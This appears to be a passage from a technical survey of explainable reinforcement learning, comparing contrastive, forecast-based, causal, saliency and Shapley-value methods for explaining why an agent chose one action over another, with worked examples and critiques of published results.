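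The bonus should make up for whatever the suggested action (the foil) loses. The printed formula, presumably by mistake, subtracts the agent's reward from the foil's, so the bonus is negative exactly when the foil earns less reward. Immediate rewards are also a doubtful measure, because two steps along empty corridors earn the same reward even if one leads away from the goal. A working version has to close the gap between the two actions' Q-values, as the paper's worked example requires.

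The method then simulates both policies for n steps, using an existing or separately trained transition model. It converts the resulting states and actions into terms that people understand. Small classifiers recognise concepts such as "next to a trap", and others predict outcomes such as "in the forest" or "at the goal", which the designer marks as good or bad. The explanation lists either what appears on the agent's path but not on the foil's, or everything that appears on only one of the two paths.

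This list omits whatever the futures share, as a contrastive explanation should. But it also omits how often and in what order things happen, and it can omit risks. When events involve chance, van der Waa and colleagues suggest following the most probable transition at each step. In the crowded building, turning right leads to a collision one time in ten, so the most probable path contains no collision. The list would mention the crowd but not the risk of collision, which is why the crowd matters. Van der Waa and colleagues also mention building a full chain of possible states, which would keep the risk but be harder to summarise. They illustrated the method on one small grid and left tests in larger environments for later.

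Fixed paths have a similar problem with chance. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) shows this with a simulated robot that searches a grid for a missing person, using only noisy clues about where the person is. Finding the person earns 500 points, and visiting a marked cell earns 3. After the search, a user who knows where the person was might ask why the robot didn't visit the marked cell and then go straight to the person. In that run, the user's path would have scored 334 points, while the robot's scored 270.

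The robot didn't know where the person was, though, so Kraske and colleagues compare the robot's policy with the user's path over all the places where the person could have been. The discounted frequency of finding the person is 0.731 for the policy and 0.296 for the path. With the marked cell included, the two are worth about 366 and 150 points. In a replay of the one run, the robot would have seemed to choose badly.

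This comparison needs a known model of the problem. It is also somewhat unfair to the user because it keeps the route fixed, while a person following that route would change course on spotting a clue. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a foil that responds to observations would be closer to how users reason.

### Forecasts that the agent learns in training

All these comparisons depend on the simulator. If its designers left out the people in the corridors, both futures look safe and the robot's detour looks pointless. If the simulator is learned from data, small errors at each step also accumulate over a long simulation, as Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*.

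Even a perfect simulator can give the wrong reason for an agent's action, because it shows what would happen now, while the agent acts on what it learned to expect in training. Suppose people often stepped in front of the robot in the building where it was trained, but don't in the building where it works now. A simulation of the current building would show no collisions, but the robot would still turn left to avoid them.

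*What Did You Think Would Happen?* proves with a small example that an agent's Q-values can't show which future it expects. The agent starts in a state with two actions, each leading to a different state. In both of those states, one action earns 2 points and the other earns 1. Without discounting, both first actions are worth 2, so an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily may plan to take either one. The start state's value is 2 in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which route the agent intends to take.

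This proof relies on a tie between two equally good policies. The two office buildings with matching Q-values show that the ambiguity extends beyond such ties. The theorem rules out training a program to guess an agent's intentions from its Q-values alone, but it doesn't rule out simulation, since a simulator adds information that the Q-values lack.

The paper's remedy is to have the agent learn a belief map, H, along with its Q-values. For each state and action, the map holds the expected discounted number of later visits to every state-action pair. Khan and colleagues calculated similar frequencies from known probabilities, while a belief map comes from experience. After each step, the agent updates it by

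H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a′) − H(s, a)]

where 1(s, a) marks the pair just visited and a′ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state s′. This is the Q-learning update with a mark in place of the reward. If both tables start at zero, and the reward depends only on the state and action, then at every stage of training

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x, b] · R(x, b), summed over all states x and actions b.

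The map therefore accounts for the whole Q-value, including any errors in it. The paper shows this with two blackjack players, one well trained and one trained badly on a small, fixed set of past games. The badly trained player's belief map showed that it overestimated how often it would go bust after taking a card, which explained why it stopped too early. Simulating its games would not have revealed this, because the simulations would have shown only how often it really went bust.

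In Taxi, a standard test in which an agent collects and delivers a passenger, the difference between two maps showed two equally good routes. In another state, the map for the second-best action showed the taxi getting stuck in place.

Belief maps require changing how the agent is trained, and they need a small environment. Taxi has only 500 states and six actions, but a full set of maps for it would hold nine million numbers. With neural networks, which start from random values, the guarantee no longer holds and the map may show an intention the agent doesn't have. The paper suggests shrinking the maps by predicting human concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of individual states.

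### Computing the Q-value from the forecast

The general tool for such predictions is the generalised value function, which replaces the reward with any quantity f that the designer chooses:

Q_f(s, a) = expected value of f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

where f₀ is the quantity at the present step, f₁ at the next step, and so on. The quantity could be the energy the robot uses, its change in height, or a 1 for every step it spends in a crowd. Reward decomposition is the special case where the quantities are reward types, and a belief map uses one quantity for every state-action pair.

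These forecasts are easy to compare, but an agent may predict that turning right uses more energy without its choice depending on energy at all. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, close this gap by making the agent calculate its Q-values from the forecasts:

Q(s, a) = C(Q_F(s, a))

Q_F is a list of predicted quantities with human-readable names, and C is a neural network that combines them into one value. The state affects the agent's choice only through these predictions, so comparing the predictions for two actions explains how the agent actually chose between them. The design is called an embedded self-prediction model because the agent predicts the results of the policy that its own predictions produce.

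That circularity could make training unstable. They prove that a table-based version learns the optimal policy and arbitrarily accurate forecasts if the chosen quantities carry enough information and the algorithm updates its training targets infrequently enough. The neural version has no such guarantee.

If C is a weighted sum, each quantity's contribution to the preference is its weight times the difference between its two predictions. For a more complicated C, they use integrated gradients, a method that averages C's sensitivity to each quantity along a straight line from the predictions for one action to those for the other.

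Suppose C multiplies the number of parcels delivered by the number of battery bars left. Turning left should give 3 parcels and 2 bars, for a value of 6. Turning right should give 1 parcel and 1 bar, for a value of 1. On the straight line between these points, C's average sensitivity is 1.5 to parcels and 2 to battery bars. The difference of 2 parcels contributes 3 points and the difference of 1 bar contributes 2, which add up to the gap of 5.

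Lin, Lam and Fern call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the difference in Q-values in this way. This check is useful, but it doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Changing the parcels first and then the battery would give 2 points to the parcels and 3 to the battery, with the same total. The method can then shorten the list of contributions to a minimal sufficient explanation, as Juozapaitis and colleagues did for reward types.

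In ten training runs each on Lunar Lander and Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), the new agents eventually scored as well as standard ones. The third test was Tug of War, a two-player strategy game that Lin, Lam and Fern built inside StarCraft II. Their agent, which predicted 17 quantities, learned to win nearly every game against its training opponent. A standard agent also had to pass its information through 17 numbers, but it wasn't trained to make them predict anything in particular. It never learned to play. By the end of training, the predictions were also accurate when checked against simulations.

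The explanations exposed two flaws. In Cart Pole, the agent correctly pushed left when the cart was about to run off the right end of the track. In the mirror image of that state, it pushed left again, towards the nearer end. The explanation showed that the agent was attending to the angle of the pole and had not learned how much the left boundary mattered.

In Tug of War, the agent faced a large attack in the bottom lane and had the money to defend against it, but bought a single building and lost. The damage it expected to do in the top lane later contributed most to that choice, so it seemed to be saving up. The agent had never lost to such an attack in training. The explanation identified the actual fault because the agent's choice came from this wrong forecast.

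However, a designer has to name the quantities in advance and train the agent with this architecture from the start. If the designer leaves out something important, the agent may play worse or encode the missing information in a quantity with a misleading name.

### Influence of each source of reward

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent's policy alone and train additional models beside it. Each model, called an influence predictor, learns how strongly one source of reward affects each state:

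U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from source c and the maximum is over the next actions a′. To answer "why not up?", the method simulates the agent's path and the path that starts with the user's action. It averages each predictor along both paths and turns the differences into a sentence. One example reads "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer".

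Because of the absolute value and the maximum, an influence predictor measures how large and how close a danger is, not how much the agent expects to lose from it. For a staircase with a penalty of 10 and γ of 0.9, the influence is 10 right next to the stairs and 9 one step further away. These values assume that the agent heads for the stairs as directly as it can, even if the trained agent would never step onto them. HRA's separate Q-values are based on the same kind of assumption.

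That answer can still be helpful, because the user learns that blocking off the stairs might change the route. But "I fear falling" suggests that a risk of falling determined the agent's choice, and a high influence value doesn't establish that. The method works with many training algorithms, but it has to observe the agent's training and needs a simulator or a learned world model to produce the two paths.

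### When will the reward arrive?

Generalised value functions still add everything up over time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, its expected rewards are:

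| Steps from now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Q-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone goes down only because the coins arrive sooner. Splitting the rewards into coins and treasure would not have made this clear.

Their method, temporal reward decomposition, makes the agent's network output such a row for every action. The row has one entry for each of the next N rewards and a last entry for all later rewards, and the entries add up to the Q-value. Training updates each entry using the entry one place earlier in the next state's row, because a reward that is five steps away now will be four steps away after the next move. The method can look further ahead without a larger network by grouping several steps into one entry.

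Towers and colleagues converted existing Atari agents instead of training from scratch. The new agents, trained partly to imitate the originals, scored 399 in Breakout (the original scored 387), 1,444 in Space Invaders (1,324) and 2,756 in Ms. Pac-Man (2,433). Training ran about 10% slower. The explanations describe the new agents, whose Q-values are close but not identical to those of the originals.

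In the submarine game Seaquest, firing was compared with a foil of doing nothing for one step. Firing brought a reward slightly sooner, but after that the expected rewards were the same. This is probably because an agent forced to hold its fire shoots a moment later, so a foil that lasts only one step can make almost no difference.

Ruggeri and colleagues predict events as well as rewards. For any outcome o, they define the expected future outcome O_h(s, a) as the average of o at h steps after action a, if the agent follows its policy in between. When o is 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability of the event at that step. The generalised value function is then the discounted sum of these numbers:

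Q_o(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

Temporal policy decomposition learns the expected total over one step, two steps and so on up to a horizon H, then subtracts each total from the next to find the amount expected at each step. It can learn from exploratory moves, so it also produces forecasts for actions the policy avoids. When the totals are stored in a table, they provably converge to the right values under the usual conditions on exploration and learning rates.

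If every outcome lies between −1 and 1, cutting the forecast off after H steps leaves out at most γ^H / (1 − γ) of the value. For H = 30, this limit is about 4% of the largest possible value when γ = 0.9 and 74% when γ = 0.99. In the second case, an explanation could omit most of what the agent is working towards. Temporal reward decomposition at least shows the size of the value beyond the horizon in its last entry.

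They tested the method on a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of leaving the taxi where it is. Running out of fuel loses 100 points, and dropping off the passenger earns 20. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pickup after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it showed the taxi refuelling first and reaching the passenger at step 18 at the earliest. The policy had learned a threshold between 9 and 10 units, which the first move or two would not reveal.

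In another state, the taxi preferred south to east. Going south meant an early pickup, but also about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at the sixth step. Going east meant refuelling first. The two routes had similar fuel risks over the whole forecast, and the taxi preferred south because that route was shorter. A simulation of the most probable path could have hidden the risk of going south. A designer who saw that risk might want to raise the penalty for running out of fuel.

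Ruggeri and colleagues compared the forecasts with exact values and concluded that the forecasts were reliable. The average squared errors were at most 0.0006, but most events are unlikely at most steps, which keeps the average low. Individual errors could be much larger, especially for actions that the policy didn't choose, where the forecast probability of a drop-off was wrong by as much as 0.44 and that of running out of fuel by as much as 0.34. These errors matter for contrastive explanations because a foil is always an action that the agent didn't choose.

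Even exact forecasts can mislead if they treat each step separately. A 50% chance of a reward at step 30 and the same chance at step 31 could mean one certain reward with uncertain timing, or an even chance of two rewards or none. A cautious person would treat these two cases differently, but their forecasts are the same.

### Causal models of what an action leads to

A forecast that more barracks will be followed by a victory doesn't explain how the barracks help. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), Madumal and colleagues address this with a causal graph whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. In their action influence model, each arrow is also associated with an action. Their main example is a simplified StarCraft II game with four actions and nine variables, such as the numbers of barracks and soldiers.

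*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) points out that this amounts to a separate causal model for each action. Each model has one equation per variable, so the StarCraft II example has up to 36 equations. The original method also requires an expert to supply the graph.

To explain an action, the program follows the arrows from the variable that the action changes to the variables that bring reward. For example, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which allows more soldiers, who destroy enemy units and buildings. The explanation keeps the immediate effect, the last step before the reward, and the reward itself.

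The contrastive answers are less convincing. In the survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the answer to "why not build barracks?" is roughly that a supply depot is more desirable because the goal is to destroy enemy units and buildings. But in the same graph, barracks also lead to more soldiers and more destruction, so the answer fails Lipton's Difference Condition.

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) acknowledges a more basic limitation of the method. The equations describe the environment rather than the agent's policy, so they show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. An agent that builds depots because of a quirk in its training would get the same sensible explanation as one that builds them because it needs them.

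The paper's solution is to train a small decision tree to imitate the agent, and to cite only variables that appear both in the tree's reasons for the action and on the action's causal chain. In its example, the tree's reasons for building a depot are that the agent has four soldiers and one barracks. The number of barracks isn't on the causal chain, so the final explanation mentions only the soldiers and the goal. This makes the explanation simpler, but if the agent was reacting to a variable that doesn't affect the outcome, the filter removes the evidence of that fault.

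The same paper adds a recurrent neural network that predicts which later action the current one makes possible, which the paper calls the distal action. The program can then explain that the agent builds barracks so that it can train soldiers, who will attack. The network learns from the agent's past sequences, so it can predict a next step that is typical of the agent but wrong for an unusual situation.

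More recent work tries to do without the expert's graph. The 2023 method learns a graph using statistical tests of which variables are independent. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object that such tests are slow and that tying every arrow to an action makes little sense in a game where many units act at once. The arrows in their graph connect only features that experts have named, such as the number of barracks on each side.

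For every pair of features, CausalXRL fits a model that uses the value of one to predict the change in the other, accounting for the remaining features. It then raises the first feature one standard deviation above its average and recalculates the prediction. If at least 97.5% of the resulting estimates have the same sign, it draws an arrow between the two features. A global graph covers all the recorded games, and a local graph uses the same fitted models to estimate the strength of each arrow in a particular state.

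Zhang and colleagues tested whether the local graphs could predict the agent's actions:

| Environment | CausalXRL | Decision tree | Linear model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart Pole | 91.4% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| Lunar Lander | 88.7% | 85.1% | 81.3% |
| PongDuel | 90.2% | 88.3% | 81.5% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 86.0% | 80.3% | 75.3% |

In MicroRTS-Lite, a small strategy game, it built the global graph in half a second, while two standard algorithms based on independence tests took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds. The accuracy figures cover only cases in which the graph included a cause for the action. They also measure how well the graph predicts the agent's choice, not whether its arrows show what would follow from another choice.

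In one MicroRTS state, the local graph suggested that building barracks would lead to more long-range units, which would reduce the enemy's heavy units. This then happened in the game. The graph also suggested that producing heavy units would have the same effect, and a simulation of that alternative ended with one of them destroying an enemy heavy unit. These two results are encouraging but are a weak test of the method, because combat units are designed to destroy enemy units.

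The arrows are causal only if no omitted factor influences both ends. Zhang and colleagues assume this because they take their features to include all the relevant variables. In MicroRTS, however, the features are counts of units, not their positions. If an enemy is close to the base, the agent might build long-range units, while soldiers already there might kill the enemy. The graph could then show the new units as the cause of kills that the soldiers made. Zhang and colleagues had to add elapsed time as a feature for a similar reason. Without it, events that merely happen at the same stage of a game can look like cause and effect.

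They describe the graphs as stand-ins for the agent's behaviour that don't recover its internal reasoning. The data also come from games the trained agent played, so the graphs have the least evidence about strategies the agent avoids. Questions about a foil are usually about such strategies.

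## Which features of the current state favour the chosen action over the alternatives?

Forecasts and causal graphs describe an action's expected consequences. Other methods explain the action by features of what the agent observes when it acts, such as the crowd in the right corridor. They assign each feature an attribution, a number for how much it contributes to some output of the agent. The meaning of this number depends on which output the method examines and what it substitutes for a removed feature.

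### Blurring part of the screen

Agents that play Atari games receive the screen as an image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) blurred one small patch of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's policy changed. If s′ is the state with the patch blurred, the patch's attribution is

S = ½ Σₐ [π(s, a) − π(s′, a)]²

where π(s, a) is the probability of action a. (They used the scores that the network computes just before turning them into probabilities, but the idea is the same.) Repeating this at regular intervals across the screen produces a saliency map. A second map shows which patches affect the agent's estimate of its future reward.

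Such a map can show when an agent is cheating. Greydanus and colleagues trained one agent on screens with extra pixels that revealed a stronger player's move, and the map showed that the agent relied on them. But squaring the differences removes their sign, so the map does not show whether a patch favours the chosen action or counts against it. A bright patch may also matter only to the choice between two other actions.

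People also use the maps to infer an agent's strategy. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good players dig a tunnel so that the ball can bounce around behind the wall. Maps for strong agents highlighted the tunnel, suggesting that the agents had learned this strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested interpretations like this one by changing the game. An agent that aims for tunnels should respond to one wherever it is, but when they moved the tunnel, the highlighting didn't reliably move with it.

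In Amidar, another Atari game, the maps highlighted the score display, as if the agent used its score to decide what to do. Atrey, Clary and Jensen altered the displayed score in several ways. The agent's performance fell by different amounts depending on the alteration, but the maps stayed much the same. The display therefore mattered to the agent, but the maps didn't show how much. The researchers concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent, but that experiments are needed to test them.

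### Effects on one action

SARFA, which Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Explain Your Move*, ties the map to the chosen action. It first converts the agent's Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

It then removes a feature and measures two things. The first is how much of its share the chosen action â loses:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The second is how little the removal affects the other actions relative to each other:

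K = 1 / (1 + D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the other actions' shares, rescaled to add up to 1, after and before the removal. SARFA combines Δp and K with a harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose that erasing the robot's battery reading lowers every Q-value by 3 points. A method based only on the Q-value for turning left would rate the reading as important, although it gives no reason to prefer left. The formula avoids this by using Δp, which is 0 here because the actions' shares don't change. Turning left can also lose share just because some other action has gained value, so the formula includes K, which lowers the attribution of features that mainly affect the other actions.

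This second correction has a cost when the question names a foil. Suppose the robot can turn left, turn right or wait, and that erasing three features has these effects:

| Feature erased | Left | Right | Wait | Change in policy (S from the first formula) | SARFA | Fall in Q(left) − Q(right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | | | |
| Parcel's address | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 1.79 |
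| Crowd in the right corridor | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 2.40 |
| Green light at the right corridor | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0 | −1.39 |

SARFA scores the address above the crowd because erasing the crowd changes how turning right compares with waiting. But for someone asking "why left rather than right?", the crowd matters more, as the last column shows. The green light is a reason to turn right, but SARFA gives it a score of zero because the harmonic mean makes sense only when Δp is positive. The map therefore shows features that favour turning left over all the other actions taken together, and leaves out features that count against turning left.

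### A map for every action

Removing one patch at a time can miss features that matter together. If two sharks are close enough for the agent to fire at either, erasing one changes nothing, so neither appears on the map. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025) make this kind of objection to both earlier methods in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, and propose VisionMask, which learns whole maps instead.

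VisionMask is a separate neural network, adapted from one that divides images into objects and background. For each state, it produces one map per action, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. While VisionMask trains, the agent stays fixed and receives the screen masked by each map in turn. Pixels with values near 1 remain visible, and the others fade into a plain background.

Let z(i, j) be the agent's score for action j when it receives the screen through the map for action i, and let a be the action it chose. Apart from a constant factor, the training minimises the sum of two losses that contrast the actions:

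L_pos = −log [exp z(a, a) / Σⱼ exp z(a, j)]

L_neg = −log [exp z(a, a) / Σᵢ exp z(i, a)]

L_pos is low if the chosen action's map makes the agent prefer that action to the others. L_neg is low if this map supports the chosen action better than the other actions' maps do. A third loss, which contrasts features, is low if the pixels a map leaves out give the agent no reason to prefer any action. The last loss limits the maps' size, since a map that showed the whole screen would otherwise do well.

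Although the method produces one map per action, the losses don't ensure that the map for an unchosen action shows the evidence for that action. In a state where the agent turned left, the map for "right" only has to be poor evidence for turning left; it doesn't have to make the agent turn right. The network does learn which features support turning right from states where the agent did so, and it may apply this to other states, but Zuo and colleagues deliberately trained for faithfulness to the chosen action alone.

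They tested VisionMask in Super Mario Bros, three Atari games, the three-dimensional shooting game VizDoom and a motorway simulator. They compared it with the method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, and three tools made for image classifiers: LIME, RISE and Explainer, which also learns its maps. Three of their measures concern faithfulness:

- Accuracy is the percentage of states in which the agent picks the same action when it receives the screen through the map.
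- Deletion removes pixels from the screen, starting with those that have the highest attributions, and plots the probability of the chosen action against the number removed. The score is the area under this curve. A low score is better, because removing the important pixels should quickly make the action unlikely.
- Insertion adds pixels in the same order, so a high score is better.

The table gives VisionMask's score in each environment, followed by the best score among the five other methods:

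| Environment | Accuracy (%) | Deletion (%) | Insertion (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9 / 92.2 | 20.4 / 18.9 | 67.6 / 49.0 |
| Enduro | 98.7 / 90.3 | 32.9 / 33.3 | 41.2 / 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 99.6 / 95.3 | 6.4 / 7.6 | 34.3 / 30.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7 / 97.6 | 17.0 / 18.8 | 62.8 / 59.2 |
| VizDoom | 87.8 / 84.2 | 14.2 / 14.4 | 18.1 / 17.6 |
| Motorway | 98.1 / 97.6 | 19.8 / 20.0 | 25.8 / 25.6 |

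VisionMask came first in every comparison except deletion in Super Mario Bros, but many of its leads are small. SARFA had the second-best deletion score in all three Atari games, although its accuracy in Super Mario Bros was only 16.9%. The accuracy comparison also favours VisionMask because its training optimises almost the same quantity, while SARFA's maps rate patches one by one and were not designed to mask the agent's input.

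It is also unclear how much the contrast between actions contributes. When Zuo and colleagues added the losses step by step in Super Mario Bros, the contrast between actions alone gave an insertion score of 56.7. Adding the contrast between features barely changed the score, to 56.5, and adding the size limit raised it to 67.6. They never removed the contrast between actions, so the evidence for its contribution is VisionMask's lead over Explainer, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

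The scores also depend on what fills the hidden pixels. Replacing them with black instead of the game's background lowered the insertion score from 67.5 to 51.7 but improved the deletion score from 20.4 to 16.8. The drop in insertion is larger than VisionMask's lead over the next-best method in five of the six environments.

### Dividing the credit among features

Shapley values take combinations of features into account directly. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players. If F is the set of all features and v(C) is the output when only the features in C are known, the Shapley value of feature i is

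φᵢ = Σ_{C ⊆ F∖{i}} [|C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties can win a vote together and none can win alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

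Shapley values are the only way of dividing the credit among features that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference in value between knowing all the features and knowing none. Features that always make the same difference get equal shares, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. If one output is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

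The conditions don't determine what v should measure. The framework of Beechey and colleagues, called SVERL, has three targets: the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. Their example is a car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance of its destination. Each action costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. At the first junction the sign reads "right, 10 miles", but both roads are equally good. At the second it reads "left, 2 miles", and turning right would take the car off the map. The contributions of direction and distance are equal in every case:

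| Target | What v(C) measures | Each feature's share, first junction | Each feature's share, second junction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour | The probability of the chosen action | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcomes | The expected reward if the car knew only C at this junction | 0 | +2.5 |
| Predictions | An estimate of the expected reward by someone who knows only C | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The first sign affects where the car goes but not its expected score, so it gets credit only for behaviour. At the second junction, a car that couldn't detect the sign would turn at random, which would lower its expected score from 9 points to 4. The two features share credit for this 5-point difference. The predictions concern only what an observer can infer. The first sign shows that the car is still at the earlier junction, where its expected score is 8 points, below the average of 8.5 for the two junctions.

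A feature can change an agent's estimate of an action's value without affecting which action it chooses. Some researchers had applied SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, to these value estimates and mistakenly treated the results as reasons for the agent's behaviour. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, illustrate the problem with a small grid in which the best move is always north. In one starting square, the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5 for the Q-value of moving north, because it shows that the goal is farther away than average, but the agent would move north whatever it knew about its position.

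Even the behaviour values don't yet explain to the bystander why the robot turned left rather than right. They add up to the action's probability in this state minus its average probability over the states the agent visits, so the foil is the agent's own behaviour in other states. They suit someone who asks why the robot turned left when it turned right yesterday.

### What replaces a missing feature?

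A policy needs all its inputs, so an explanation method has to define what the agent would do without some of them. SVERL usually takes the conditional approach, which averages the policy over the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them. SHAP normally takes the marginal approach, which draws the missing values from other states whether or not they fit the known ones.

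The conditional and marginal approaches can give different answers about the same agent. Suppose the car's policy uses only the arrow and ignores the distance. The conditional approach still assigns 0.25 each to direction and distance at the first junction, because "10 miles" always appears with a right arrow in the states that the car visits. The marginal approach assigns 0.5 to direction and 0 to distance.

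The marginal answer looks more faithful, but computing it requires testing the policy on signs the car never encounters, such as "right, 2 miles". This is harmless if the policy ignores distance. But a neural network that takes both inputs could respond to such signs in any way, and its response would affect the explanation of a state the car does encounter.

Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional approach for this reason. They add that trained networks rarely ignore an input completely, so the marginal approach's guarantee of zero credit for unused features seldom applies. However, the conditional approach cannot distinguish a feature that the agent uses from one that merely accompanies it, which anyone trying to find out what to fix would need to do. If coat stands were always near crowds, it would credit both for a detour, even if the robot reacted to only one of them.

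### The difference between two actions

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, object that SVERL analyses contributions to expected reward and can't say why an agent chose one action over another. Their counterfactual Shapley values use the gap between two Q-values as the output:

v(C) = Q_C(s, a*) − Q_C(s, a)

Here a* is the best action, a is the foil, and Q_C comes from an agent trained with only the features in C. A second version uses the average gap between the best action and all the others.

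One of their tests uses a small grid where moving right is always best. In one corner, the ordinary Shapley values for moving right are 3.2 for the first coordinate and 7.8 for the second, the coordinate that moving right changes. The values for moving right rather than up are 0 and 2. As with reward types, the subtraction cancels what the two actions share, so only the second coordinate favours moving right over moving up.

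The objection to SVERL is mostly mistaken. In its 2025 form, SVERL gives separate Shapley values for the probability of each action, and Beechey and colleagues had already included that calculation in the 2023 paper that Shi and colleagues cite. The Shapley value of a difference between two quantities equals the difference between their Shapley values, so subtracting one action's values from another's gives each feature's contribution to the preference between them. At the first road sign, each feature contributes 0.25 to the probability of turning right and −0.25 to that of turning left, so it contributes 0.5 to the preference for right. The same rule holds for Shi and colleagues' grid results, where every counterfactual value equals the difference between two of their ordinary values, apart from rounding.

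They are right that SVERL doesn't present this subtraction as an answer to a contrastive question. Their use of Q-values also has an advantage, because a gap between Q-values can show whether left beat right narrowly or easily. The probabilities don't show this for a greedy agent, which gives its chosen action a probability of 1 and all the others 0.

The weak point is Q_C. Obtaining it by training a new agent for every set of features would require 15 agents for a state with only four features. Beechey and colleagues rejected retraining because a new agent solves a different problem, and its policy may not resemble what the original agent would do without the missing features. Learning from partial information may also fail to converge.

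In one Taxi state, dropping off the passenger is the best action. Shi and colleagues compare it with the lowest-ranked movement and report contributions of −3.9, −1.9, −0.3 and 0.2 for the four features, which add up to −5.9. If v(∅) is 0, as the paper assumes, the contributions should add up to the advantage of dropping off the passenger, which can't be negative. This suggests that either v(∅) wasn't 0 or the Q-values were inaccurate. In both cases, the signs of the contributions are hard to interpret.

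### The cost of exact values

Calculating a feature's Shapley value requires a comparison for every combination of the other features, and under the conditional approach each comparison requires an average over all the states. The computation needed for one exact explanation therefore grows as 2ⁿ × |S|, where n is the number of features and |S| the number of states. Beechey and colleagues describe a Minesweeper board with 16 squares and about 175,000 states as near the feasible limit. For this board, the product is about 11 billion.

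*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, November 2025) presents a faster method called FastSVERL. It trains one neural network to predict the agent's action probabilities in a state when some of that state's feature values are hidden. Many states look the same once those values are hidden, so the best prediction is the average of the action probabilities across them, which is what the conditional approach requires. A second network learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once. Explaining outcomes takes an additional network, which estimates the reward the agent would get if certain features were hidden from it in one state.

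The method was tested on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where exact values are available. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01, which still allows typical errors of nearly 0.1. Errors of that size would matter for values as small as the 0.25 in the road-sign example. Errors in the first network also carried over to the second. A variant that replaces the first network with single sampled states avoided this problem and halved the training time.

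Among the larger versions of the game, training took about as many steps with 36 features and at least 280 billion states as it did with 24 features. But nobody can compute the exact values for games this large, so the low training error shows only that the second network agrees with the first. In one example, the explanation credited the three latest guesses, which were enough to work out the possible codes, and gave almost no credit to the empty rows. This is reassuring, but it is only one plausible picture, and Atrey, Clary and Jensen had shown that such pictures prove little.

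The method learns from states that the agent visits. If only records from earlier stages of training are available, it can give more weight to actions that the current agent is likely to take. In Mastermind, this reduced the error, but not to the level reached with fresh data.

### How reliable is SHAP for control tasks?

Most people who want Shapley values for an agent use SHAP. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, 2024) tests it on six tasks in which the agent controls a lunar lander's engines or the joints of a simulated robot. The actions are continuous quantities such as thrust, and SHAP explains how far each one is from its average.

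SHAP takes its replacement values from a collection of recorded states, and using a larger collection takes longer. Engelhardt and colleagues found that five states were enough to bring the error well below the normal spread of the SHAP values, and that choosing representative states by clustering worked better than drawing them at random. They measured error against SHAP's own results with 1,000 states, so the test shows that a small collection is a good substitute for a large one, but not whether the marginal approach was right for these agents.

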